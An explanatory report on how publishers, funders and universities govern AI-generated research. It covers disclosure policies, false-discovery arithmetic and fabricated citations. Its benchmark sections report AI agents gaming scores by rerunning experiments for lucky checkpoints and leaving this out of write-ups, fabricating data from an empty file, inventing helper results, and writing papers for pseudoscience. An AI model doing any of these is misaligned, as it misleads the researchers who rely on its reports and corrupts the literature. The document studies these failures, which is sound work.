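# Conflicting goals in the governance of AI-generated scientific research

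## What is AI-generated research, and what do institutions want from it?

In AI-generated research, an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a substantial part of the ideas, analysis, proof or text. In AI-assisted research, people do the main intellectual work and use AI for tasks such as editing, coding or searching the literature. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major scientific publisher has issued requirements since 2023 for authors to disclose their use of AI. Funders, universities and governments have added their own rules and guidance. These policies have four goals: keeping research honest, providing work and training for human researchers, keeping the number of papers manageable, and producing as many accurate findings as possible.

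Machines did some science before chatbots existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces AI scientists back to Adam, a laboratory robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between rival hypotheses, ran them and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Language models later greatly widened the range of tasks machines could do. A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text that can write prose, computer code and mathematical arguments on request. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as web search and code execution, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal. A system of agents that takes a study from question to written paper with little human help is called an AI scientist, though King uses the term more strictly and would not apply it to a model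 merely for writing a paper. By May 2026, such a system could produce a paper for as little as $15, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Cottereau, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### From assistance to generation

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide for mathematicians by Shurui Liu of Stanford, is an example from the assisted end of the range. Liu says he wrote most of the text himself and used AI tools to correct his grammar, rephrase sentences, flag imprecise passages and help find references. The tools also made the tables and figures under his direction, and he then revised them. He states that the views are his own and takes full responsibility for the content.

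A problem about primitive sets falls in the middle. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Give each member *a* the weight 1/(*a* log *a*) and add up the weights. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the total can exceed 1 by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest member grows. The best proven bound for sets with very large members was about 1.399. Then Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got back a correct argument, as Scientific American reported in *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. The central idea is to start from a large number and keep dividing it by randomly chosen factors. Since no member of a primitive set divides another, the resulting chain of numbers can contain at most one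 member of the set, which limits how large the total can be.

The model's write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. Price and seven others, including the mathematicians Jared Duker Lichtman and Terence Tao, rebuilt the argument and used it to settle further conjectures. They published the work in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), where they credit the model's output with suggesting the method. The company Math Inc. translated a version of the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

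A team at the company Sakana AI and several universities built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and drafts the manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to a 2025 machine learning workshop with the organizers' consent. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop was much less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. Later, in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, with no human authors.

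The primitive-sets paper counts as AI-generated under the definition above because its key idea came from a model, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show that eight people wrote the paper and take responsibility for it. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) offers a scale of five levels, from purely human to autonomous research, which separates who does the work from who verifies it and who is accountable. At the third level, for instance, an AI system may carry out long stretches of a study while people keep the authority to accept or reject the result. The levels describe how control is shared and do not rank research by quality.

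### Who holds which powers

Journal editors select papers through peer review, in which other researchers in the field judge a manuscript, and they can correct or retract a paper after publication. Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 to communicate discoveries and to establish who had made them first (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*). Much of a journal's power is indirect, because hiring committees and funders read publication lists. Preprint servers, such as arXiv, post papers before peer review. Their moderators check papers lightly and can refuse them, but do not certify the ones they post. Even this light check becomes a burden as arXiv grows.

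Funders act earliest, since they choose which projects get money and can attach conditions before research begins. Universities have the most direct power over individuals because they employ researchers, award doctorates and investigate misconduct. They also have to reconcile research with education. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that universities have based their standing on both since the nineteenth century, and a tool that speeds up research may do nothing for education.

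AI companies build the systems and decide who may use them. They also publish their own results, without needing the other institutions. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts in a public code repository, where no editor had to accept them and no funder or university could block them. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

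The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give separate advice to researchers, research organisations and funders. The guidelines, which are not binding, place accountability on the people who use the tools and on their institutions.

### The four goals

Research integrity means the honesty, care and accountability with which people do and report research. Chesterman and Loy divide breaches of it into deliberate misconduct, such as falsifying evidence, and failures to take due care.

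Whether a result is true is a separate question from whether the research was done properly. A chemist who never calibrates an instrument may still report the right value. A careful team that tests for an effect at the usual 5% threshold will, where no effect exists, find one about once in twenty tries. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean certificates and was criticized over credit for earlier work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Stephen Miller objected that one proof presented an argument as new although he and a collaborator had published it in 2016. His complaint did not depend on any error in the proof. Another critic, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought the company's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit and blamed its publicity. OpenAI answered that it was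 meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

The second goal is to protect the jobs and training of human researchers. Castellacci and colleagues describe a doctorate as an apprenticeship in which students learn to write by writing and to code by debugging. They say a system that does these tasks for students can improve the paper while preventing them from learning the skills. On jobs, Liu thinks that "the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may diverge". He would put the advancement of mathematics first but still protect mathematicians who prefer to work without AI, because they may be needed later.

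The third goal is to limit automated output, because there are too few people to read it. Jimenez and colleagues want AI scientists developed, but they hold that human peer reviewers cannot keep up with plausible manuscripts produced at machine scale. In China Youth Daily's *AI Makes Papers Easier to Write* (2026, in Chinese), Yang Pingping of the physics publisher IOP Publishing said that its submissions had grown by 55% in three years, while the share fit to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. For every 100 papers it used to receive, it now receives 155. The number worth reviewing has risen from about 64 to 69, while the number its editors must screen out has more than doubled, from about 36 to 86. Yang blamed both AI and paper mills, which sell fake papers, so the figures do not measure the effect of AI alone.

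The fourth goal is to produce as many accurate findings as possible. OpenAI hopes to "compress decades of scientific progress into years" (*Advancing the next era of national science*, 2026). Jimenez and colleagues give a reason to think AI could also widen science. Many fields contain far more possible models than people can examine, and researchers have relied on intuition to pick out a few, whereas an AI system can test candidates in bulk. Castellacci and colleagues report, but only partly accept, the argument that it should not matter how a true result came about, because science exists to produce knowledge. The argument contrasts science with chess, where consulting a computer is cheating because the game exists to test unaided thought. Universities also use past papers to predict what a person will be able to do next, which leads to a dispute over whether to value the output or the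 training.

### One correct paper, four answers

Suppose a second-year doctoral student in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, gives an AI system an open problem. The system produces a thirty-page proof and writes a paper presenting it. The proof assistant Lean verifies every step, and the student checks that the formal statement matches the theorem in plain English. The result is correct. The student understands the theorem's statement and can follow the first ten pages, but cannot explain the central argument. The student submits the paper to a journal as its only human author.

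An editor who cares only about accurate findings would publish the proof at once. The theorem is true, other mathematicians can build on it, and somebody will explain it sooner or later. Because the proof has already been verified, waiting would hold up other mathematicians' work without making the result more accurate.

The answer is less certain for integrity. If the student conceals the system's role, the paper is dishonest, however good the theorem. If the student discloses everything, including the gap in understanding, one could argue that readers know all they need. A stricter editor would reply that nobody can answer for an argument they cannot explain, and would hold the paper until the student has mastered it or found a co-author who has. The stricter editor seems to have the better case. Lean confirms that the proof works but does not check whether its main idea came from someone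 else's paper, and a student who does not understand the idea would struggle to notice if it had.

The paper may well deserve publication, but the student's supervisor would refuse to count it towards the doctorate until the student can defend the proof at a blackboard. Another student may also have spent two years on the same problem. Liu asks users not to use AI to finish a result whose main strategy someone else has already announced, since the system will not check who is working on it.

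Someone who wants to limit automated output objects less to this particular paper than to the student's ability to produce another next week, since each one would take up a referee's time. The natural remedy is to let the student submit only a few papers a year, so that the student has to choose which ones are worth reading.

Price was in much the same position as this student. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. He passed the proof to people who could judge it, and the resulting paper has authors who can explain it. Liu ranks people who understand a solution and explain it to others above those who obtained it with the tool. Passing the proof to experts would also satisfy the stricter editor in the invented case, but it takes experts' time, which limits on output are meant to save.

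### What a rule can act on

Institutions can regulate the process that produced the research, the output, the volume of output, or the person who answers for it.

| Rule acts on | Question it settles | Example | Effect on the student's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Who or what did the work? | AI disclosure, or a ban on AI-written text | Disclosure lets it through with a label; a ban shuts out a true theorem |
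| Output | Is it right? | Checking that cited works exist; requiring a machine-checked proof | It passes, and the gap in understanding goes unnoticed |
| Volume | How much may one person submit? | A submission cap, which limits papers or grant applications in a given period | It passes and uses up one of the student's places |
| Person | Who answers for it? | Requiring a human author who can defend the work | It passes if a signature is enough and fails if the author must explain the proof |

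These points do not match the goals one to one. A submission cap saves referees' time, and it may also lead authors to take more care over each paper. An output rule directly promotes accuracy, but it would not have addressed Miller's complaint.

The rules also differ in what it takes to enforce them. Editors see only the finished manuscript, so to enforce a process rule they have to rely on the author's word or on clues in the text. Gao Yandong, a policy researcher quoted by China Youth Daily, wants research governance to look beyond the finished paper to its sources, how it was made and the human checks on it, which would require authors to keep records. How hard an output rule is to enforce depends on the field. A computer can recheck a Lean proof, while repeating a clinical trial may take years. To enforce a volume rule, an institution needs only a count and a reliable way to tell authors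 apart.

Chesterman and Loy recount that journals barred AI systems from authorship after some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author in 2022 and 2023. Such rules are easy to write, but they have force only where someone can impose a penalty, as a university can on its staff. They fit poorly when a company publishes on its own website. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. The company itself takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, whereas journals expect a named researcher to do so.

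## Does more automated research mean more true findings?

One argument for maximizing output is that researchers leave many ideas untested. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that most published research extends or recombines what a field already knows, and they expect AI systems to do this kind of work on a larger scale than any research group could. Some of these researchers built Denario, a system in which several AI agents search the literature, write code and test hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of unphysical solutions.

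Automated research can also be cheap. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, at an average cost of $1,040 each. An advocate of more output can admit that many such papers will be wrong and still argue that leaving a good drug untested does more harm than wasting time on a false lead. The advocate can add that scientists have always relied on later work to expose mistakes.

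### The share of findings that are true

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how many false findings arrive along with the true ones. The positive predictive value is the share of reported positive findings that are true. It depends on the prior, which is the share of the hypotheses under test that are true to begin with, and on two properties of the test. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study reports an effect when there is none. Then:

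positive predictive value = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005).

If a research group tests 100 carefully chosen hypotheses and 20 of them are true, it would detect 16 of the true ones at the conventional power of 0.8. At the conventional false-positive rate of 0.05, 4 of the 80 false hypotheses would also pass the test by chance. The group would report 20 findings, 80% of which are true.

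Now suppose an automated laboratory tests 10,000 hypotheses. To reach that number, it has to include much less plausible ones, so assume only 2% are true. The laboratory detects 160 of the 200 true hypotheses, but it also gets positive results for 490 of the 9,800 false ones. About 25% of its 650 reported findings are true.

"More accurate findings" can therefore mean a larger number of true findings or a larger share of findings that are true, and these two goals conflict. The automated laboratory has produced ten times as many true findings, as its advocates promised, but most of its findings are false.

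Which meaning matters more depends on how many findings people can follow up. Suppose a hospital has the budget to follow up 20. If it takes them from the careful group, 16 will hold up, but if it takes them at random from the automated laboratory, only about 5 will. The hospital therefore gets fewer true findings from the laboratory, even though the laboratory produced more of them. To benefit from all 160, people would have to follow up 650 findings instead of 20, which is more than thirty times the work for ten times the result.

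The conclusion depends heavily on the 2% prior, which is an assumption. At this power and false-positive rate, a positive finding is more likely true than false whenever the prior is above about 6%. People tend to test their best ideas first, which is a reason to expect the prior to fall as testing expands. An AI system that was good at choosing hypotheses could slow this decline.

The automated laboratory can also remove most of its false findings by testing its positive findings again. If it runs a second, independent study of each of the 650, with the same power and false-positive rate, 128 true findings and about 25 false ones remain. The share that is true rises to 84%, slightly above the careful group's, and the laboratory still has eight times as many true findings. The second round adds only 6.5% to the number of studies. Alternatively, the laboratory could use a stricter threshold.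 With a false-positive rate of 0.005, and samples about 70% larger to keep the power at 0.8, it would report 160 true findings and 49 false ones.

By this arithmetic, large-scale research can still be worthwhile, but its benefit depends on how much time and money a trustworthy second test takes. A simulation may be almost free to repeat, whereas a drug trial can take years. In mathematics, machine-checked proofs bring the false-positive rate close to zero, so nearly all the findings are true even if few of the original hypotheses were likely to be.

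### Reporting whichever analysis works

A false-positive rate of 0.05 applies when each hypothesis is tested with a single analysis. A researcher or an AI agent could try five, for example by dropping outliers or changing the outcome measure, and report any that supports the hypothesis. If the five analyses are independent, the chance that at least one supports a false hypothesis is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 0.23.

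For simplicity, the table below holds power at 0.8, although five attempts would also detect more of the true effects. Even perfect power would raise the share of true findings to only about 53% for the careful group and 8% for the automated laboratory.

| Testing programme | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hypotheses, 20% true | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| The same, reporting any success in five analyses | 16 | 18 | 47% |
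| 10,000 hypotheses, 2% true | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| The same, reporting any success in five analyses | 160 | 2,217 | 7% |
| 10,000 hypotheses, 2% true, with a second test of each positive | 128 | 25 | 84% |

Five analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice the false-positive rate would lie between 0.05 and 0.23. People have always been able to run several analyses and report only the one that worked, but an agent can run hundreds overnight, and readers of the paper don't see the others.

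*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI to test whether an AI system could make a discovery in machine learning comparable to one that people had recently made. For the human discovery, Epoch AI chose SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and had no internet access.

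Neither method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for that and leaving out improvements that broke the rules of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. They think that even this gain came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Transcripts show that both had recognized this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

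### How well AI systems do research now

Epoch AI also tried newer models whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the whole explanation. The models also had trouble carrying out an idea that someone else had already shown to work. This evidence comes from one technique in one field, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

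Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less structured kind of work. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credits and full web access to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

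They rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had handled all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, though people patched one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The authors also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. This is some evidence against a steep fall in the prior, at least for the first few ideas an agent proposes.

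The agents did much worse at testing those ideas. They abandoned promising hypotheses after trials on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

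In the formula's terms, the studies had low power. If power in the automated laboratory dropped from 0.8 to 0.2, it would find 40 of its 200 true hypotheses instead of 160. It would still report 490 false findings, so fewer than 8% of its findings would be true. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, however, reported negative results. These do a different kind of harm, because a paper that wrongly reports that an idea doesn't work may discourage the next person who would have tested it properly.

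Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign of agents hiding or misrepresenting data to support a better story. The agents tended to drop their more marketable claims when experiments contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. Different incentives may explain some of the contrast. Epoch AI's models were trying to raise a number that could also go up by luck, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents were writing for a reviewer.

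The agents could also consult AI reviewers, and the one built into the system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its criticisms largely matched those of the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, but two bad papers cannot show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

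Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one experiment, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, produced many of the same failures. The first agent had underspent, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

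Kirgis and colleagues chose this laborious method because acceptance by a conference is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A developer can cheaply produce and submit many papers, then announce the one that gets in without disclosing the rest. This is the five-analyses problem with whole papers instead of analyses. To interpret a success such as The AI Scientist's workshop paper, which people had picked out as promising, a reader needs to know how many attempts came before it.

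AI agents do better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to find training methods that would remove ten model faults, such as deception and flattery, which public tests can score. The best of their methods significantly reduced the faults. Epoch AI's task also had a numerical target, but the models found a way to raise the number without improving the method. A score is therefore a safeguard only if someone other than the agent repeats the measurement.

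Results from the autumn of 2026 are similarly uneven. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on coding agents in its own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models some of the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, including planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) covers a test in which agents had 12 hours and powerful GPUs to design their own machine learning experiments. All five models fell short of the target across its 25 challenges.

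These are all tests of AI systems doing AI research or office work, where an experiment is a computer program. None of them measures the positive predictive value of AI-generated findings in fields such as medicine or ecology. To measure it, someone would have to try to replicate a random sample of such findings.

### Whether AI scientists admit failure

Sometimes a study cannot be done with the data available. Yang and colleagues built 33 research tasks around this situation, and the honest response to each was to stop and explain the problem. In one task, a file of sensor readings had nine column headings and no rows of data. The team gave the tasks to seven models, each running as a simple agent with basic tools, and human annotators judged the 231 runs against checklists prepared in advance.

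The annotators found outright misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Adding runs with unsound methods but no misconduct brings the total to 34.2%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed misconduct in one of the 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. Claude's one case was in the task with the empty sensor file. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings, and wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file.

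All seven models generated synthetic data in the missing-data tasks, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Yang and colleagues then removed the parts of the instructions that pressed the models to complete the task. The models made up data just as often as before, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, which gives readers a better chance to discard the fabricated results.

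Yang and colleagues designed every task as a trap, so their 34.2% does not estimate how often AI-generated papers contain made-up results. Ordinary research presents such a dilemma less often, and a full AI scientist may include checks that their simple agent lacked. But short tests may miss the misconduct that appears when a long project goes badly. None of the seven models cherry-picked favourable metrics in these tasks, while Epoch AI caught newer models fishing for good results after costly experiments had failed.

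*PseudoBench* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two universities, tests whether AI agents will write papers in support of worthless hypotheses. The team collected 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as designs for perpetual motion machines, and asked seven agent systems to produce a research paper supporting each one. The systems almost never refused, and they took between three and a half and fourteen minutes per paper on average. They were more likely to keep a claim intact if it concerned physics, engineering or earth science than if it concerned mathematics or mysticism, possibly because formulas and experimental language make a bad claim look more credible.

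The best "resistance" score was 27.4 out of 100. The team scored each paper on how well it resembled real research, how faithfully it kept to the claim and how persuasive it was, then subtracted the average from 100. The result is therefore not a refusal rate, and a system loses points for tidy formatting as well as for defending nonsense. The systems also had explicit instructions to support the claim, so the test measures obedience more than judgment. Even so, the result is relevant to the prior, meaning the share of submissions whose hypothesis is true. A journal used to be able to assume that whoever wrote a competent-looking paper had some training and had spent weeks on it. If anyone with a false claim, such as a perpetual motion machine, can produce such a paper in ten minutes, that share will fall.

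### Fabricated references in published papers

Laboratory tests cannot measure how much bad AI output reaches the published literature. Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are one visible sign of it. Language models produce them because they can write a plausible title and list of authors without looking anything up.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues searched the biomedical literature for fabricated citations and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026 as *Fabricated citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the main figures. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024.

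The audit covered 2,471,758 papers with 125.6 million references, HealthDay reports. Topaz and colleagues could check the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* explains the method. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record with the work the paper claimed to cite. When they didn't match, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the cited work. The audit counted a reference as an ordinary error if the work turned up under another identifier, and as a fabrication if it turned up nowhere. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

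About 91% of the references that the system flagged as fabricated were in fact fabricated, so the count includes some genuine ones. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed. Practical Neurology adds that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and used only papers in an open-access collection. Leaving out references without an identifier could matter a lot, because an invented reference may well not have one.

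The audit also cannot identify what caused the rise. Paper mills and deliberate fraud could account for some of it, along with careless use of AI. A fabricated reference shows that no author checked that entry in the bibliography, which makes it reasonable to wonder what else went unchecked, but it does not show that the paper's findings are false. Accurate references are even weaker evidence that the findings are true, because the data may still be invented, and an AI system with a search tool can supply real citations for a worthless study.

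Other audits also show that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ. Zhao and colleagues, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), examined four archives and estimated that about 147,000 non-existent citations appeared in 2025. Their rates for that year were 0.27% in PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz used, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares these results with those of the Lancet audit. Topaz's 4,046 fabrications amount to about 0.004% of the references checked between 2023 and early 2026. The different periods cannot explain such a large gap, so much of it must come from how each team searched and what it counted as fabricated. In computational linguistics, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) puts the share of conference papers with at least one fabricated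 reference at 0.28% in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025.

An audit can also be wrong. In January, İlter (2026) reported in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. In November he replaced that version with a correction, because his software had garbled references while extracting them from PDF files. Using the papers' source files instead, he found that 13 of the 9,012 references he could check were fabricated (0.14%), and 11 of those 13 came from two papers. A journal that had acted on the first version would have wrongly accused many authors.

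Fabricated references also spread. Zhao and colleagues found that bibliographic databases list them as separate entries, so people and AI systems that later search for the work may find an apparent record of it. Over time, this makes the databases less reliable for auditors who use them to detect fabrications. Jimenez and colleagues, despite their enthusiasm, warn that false findings can spread in a similar way, entering the literature through hurried review and then becoming training data for the next generation of models.

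### More papers on fewer topics

Even if every additional finding were true, researchers might be learning more about the same things. Hao, Xu, Li and Evans examined this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, January 2026). They analysed about 41 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, using a language model to identify those that had used AI in the research. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%.

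In this study, "AI" mostly means machine learning methods from the 1980s onwards, including the deep neural networks that took over in the mid-2010s. Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, appear only in the last few years of the data. A typical example is a biologist who trains a program to classify cell images. The results therefore cannot show how AI scientists will affect research. They also don't prove that AI tripled anyone's output, since productive scientists with large teams may have been the first to adopt it.

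The narrowing may occur because AI works best where data are abundant and so draws researchers towards questions that already have plenty of data. Jimenez and colleagues fear that language models will narrow research further, because groups that consult the same few models are likely to get similar suggestions.

Crowding could improve reliability if groups working on the same question checked one another's results. But Hao and colleagues found that scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less. Crowding can also raise the false-positive rate, for the same reason that trying five analyses does. If ten groups independently test one false hypothesis at the 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get a positive result, and that group is most likely to publish.

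## What do journals forbid, allow and ask authors to disclose?

Nearly all journals agree that an AI system cannot be an author. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, a survey of 49 policies by a company that sells manuscript checks, lists 45 that rule out AI authorship, four that do not address it and none that allow it. Journals agree much less on other rules, including whether an author may use AI to tidy up a sentence.

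### Why AI cannot be an author

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Use of AI by Authors* gives the standard argument against listing a chatbot as an author. An author has to be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, and a chatbot cannot be responsible for any of these. The people who submit the paper are responsible for whatever the chatbot wrote. Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* adds that AI tools have no legal status.

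Responsibility matters most after publication. If a reader finds inconsistent numbers in a paper, the journal writes to the authors, who must find the original data, reply and perhaps retract the paper. If they invented the data, their university can dismiss them. An AI system has no job or reputation to lose, and its developer may have retired the model by the time someone questions the paper.

A byline also records who did the work, which is why OpenAI objects to human bylines on proofs generated entirely by AI. Most journals use the byline to name the people who are accountable and a disclosure statement to describe what the AI did. Readers get an accurate picture only if the authors write that statement honestly and in enough detail.

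### When the authors cannot explain the central step

The doctoral student in the earlier example, who submits a machine-checked proof without understanding its central argument, can answer for its accuracy and disclose the AI's role, but would struggle to vouch for its originality. ICMJE's reason for excluding the AI system from authorship therefore applies in part to the student too.

"Responsible" can mean being liable for a mistake or being able to explain the work. The student is liable for the proof but cannot explain it. If a referee asked why one line follows from another, the AI system might well give a better explanation, though it cannot be held liable. Journals exclude AI from authorship because it cannot be liable, and most disclosure statements require authors to accept liability. A paper can therefore meet the journal's requirements with an author's signature, even if nobody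 on the byline could answer the referee.

No one named on the student's paper could explain its central step. Co-authors often can't explain each other's contributions. A surgeon on a large clinical trial may be unable to derive the statistical model, for example, but the statistician who can is also named on the paper. Computers have also done work that no person could check by hand. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, they used a program to test more than a thousand configurations, but they could still explain why those configurations were enough and how the program tested each one.

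The accountability argument supports a stronger rule, that each essential step should have at least one named author who can explain it. Referees could enforce this by questioning the authors during review, though this would delay some correct results.

Current policies differ on the student's case. Elsevier expects a manuscript to reflect the authors' own analysis and original contribution, which the student would struggle to show. Springer Nature's position is unclear. Its principles state that AI "must not determine conclusions", but it forbids using AI to generate core reasoning "without disclosure", which suggests that a disclosed proof might be acceptable.

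The BJPS AI policy (2026), from the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding, not merely at producing truths. On that view, a correct argument that its author cannot explain contributes little. The editors also assume that being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive. That assumption is easier to defend in philosophy than in medicine, where rejecting a correct finding could deny patients a treatment that works.

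### What five publishers allow

The table below compares five publishers. Elsevier's rules date from August 2026, when Zhang (2026) summarised them for the company in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*. JAMA Network, which publishes the American Medical Association's journals, revised its rules the same month, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) describes them use by use. Springer Nature set out its rules in *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026). The details for *Science* and its sister journals come from Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*.

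Manusights recorded the rules of PLOS, a non-profit publisher, in October, and its *PLOS ONE AI Policy* gives further details. On 2 December, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) announced recent updates and gave authors more guidance on disclosure. All five publishers also do not accept AI as an author.

| Publisher | Banned | Allowed if disclosed | No disclosure needed | Where the statement goes |
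|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | Inventing or altering data; making or altering primary research images; making graphical abstracts with general-purpose AI tools | Summarising literature, generating ideas, substantial rewriting, explanatory diagrams, research analysis | Basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks | A separate AI declaration; also Methods for research use and the caption for images |
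| JAMA Network | Generating or formatting references; drafting opinion pieces, letters, online comments or replies to reviewers; clinical images outside a disclosed research method | Preparing the manuscript, literature searches, translation, research methods, charts of results | Grammar and spelling checks | Acknowledgments for writing; Methods for research; the legend for charts |
| PLOS (October 2026) | Fabricating or misrepresenting primary research data | Contributions to the study or the article, including computer code | Language polishing | Methods, or Acknowledgments if there is no Methods section; the legend for figures |
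| Springer Nature | Presenting AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human; undisclosed core reasoning; fabrication; photorealistic images | Suggesting methods, finding patterns in data, drafting summaries, copy editing | No clear exemption | An AI Use Declaration at the end; also Methods for research use |
| *Science* journals | Presenting AI-generated content as original research from other sources; illustrative images without an editor's permission | Drafting, translation, data analysis, code that changes what a program does, editing charts of results | Improving the clarity of language, literature searches, gathering references | Acknowledgments for writing and charts; Methods for research; a note in the cover letter |

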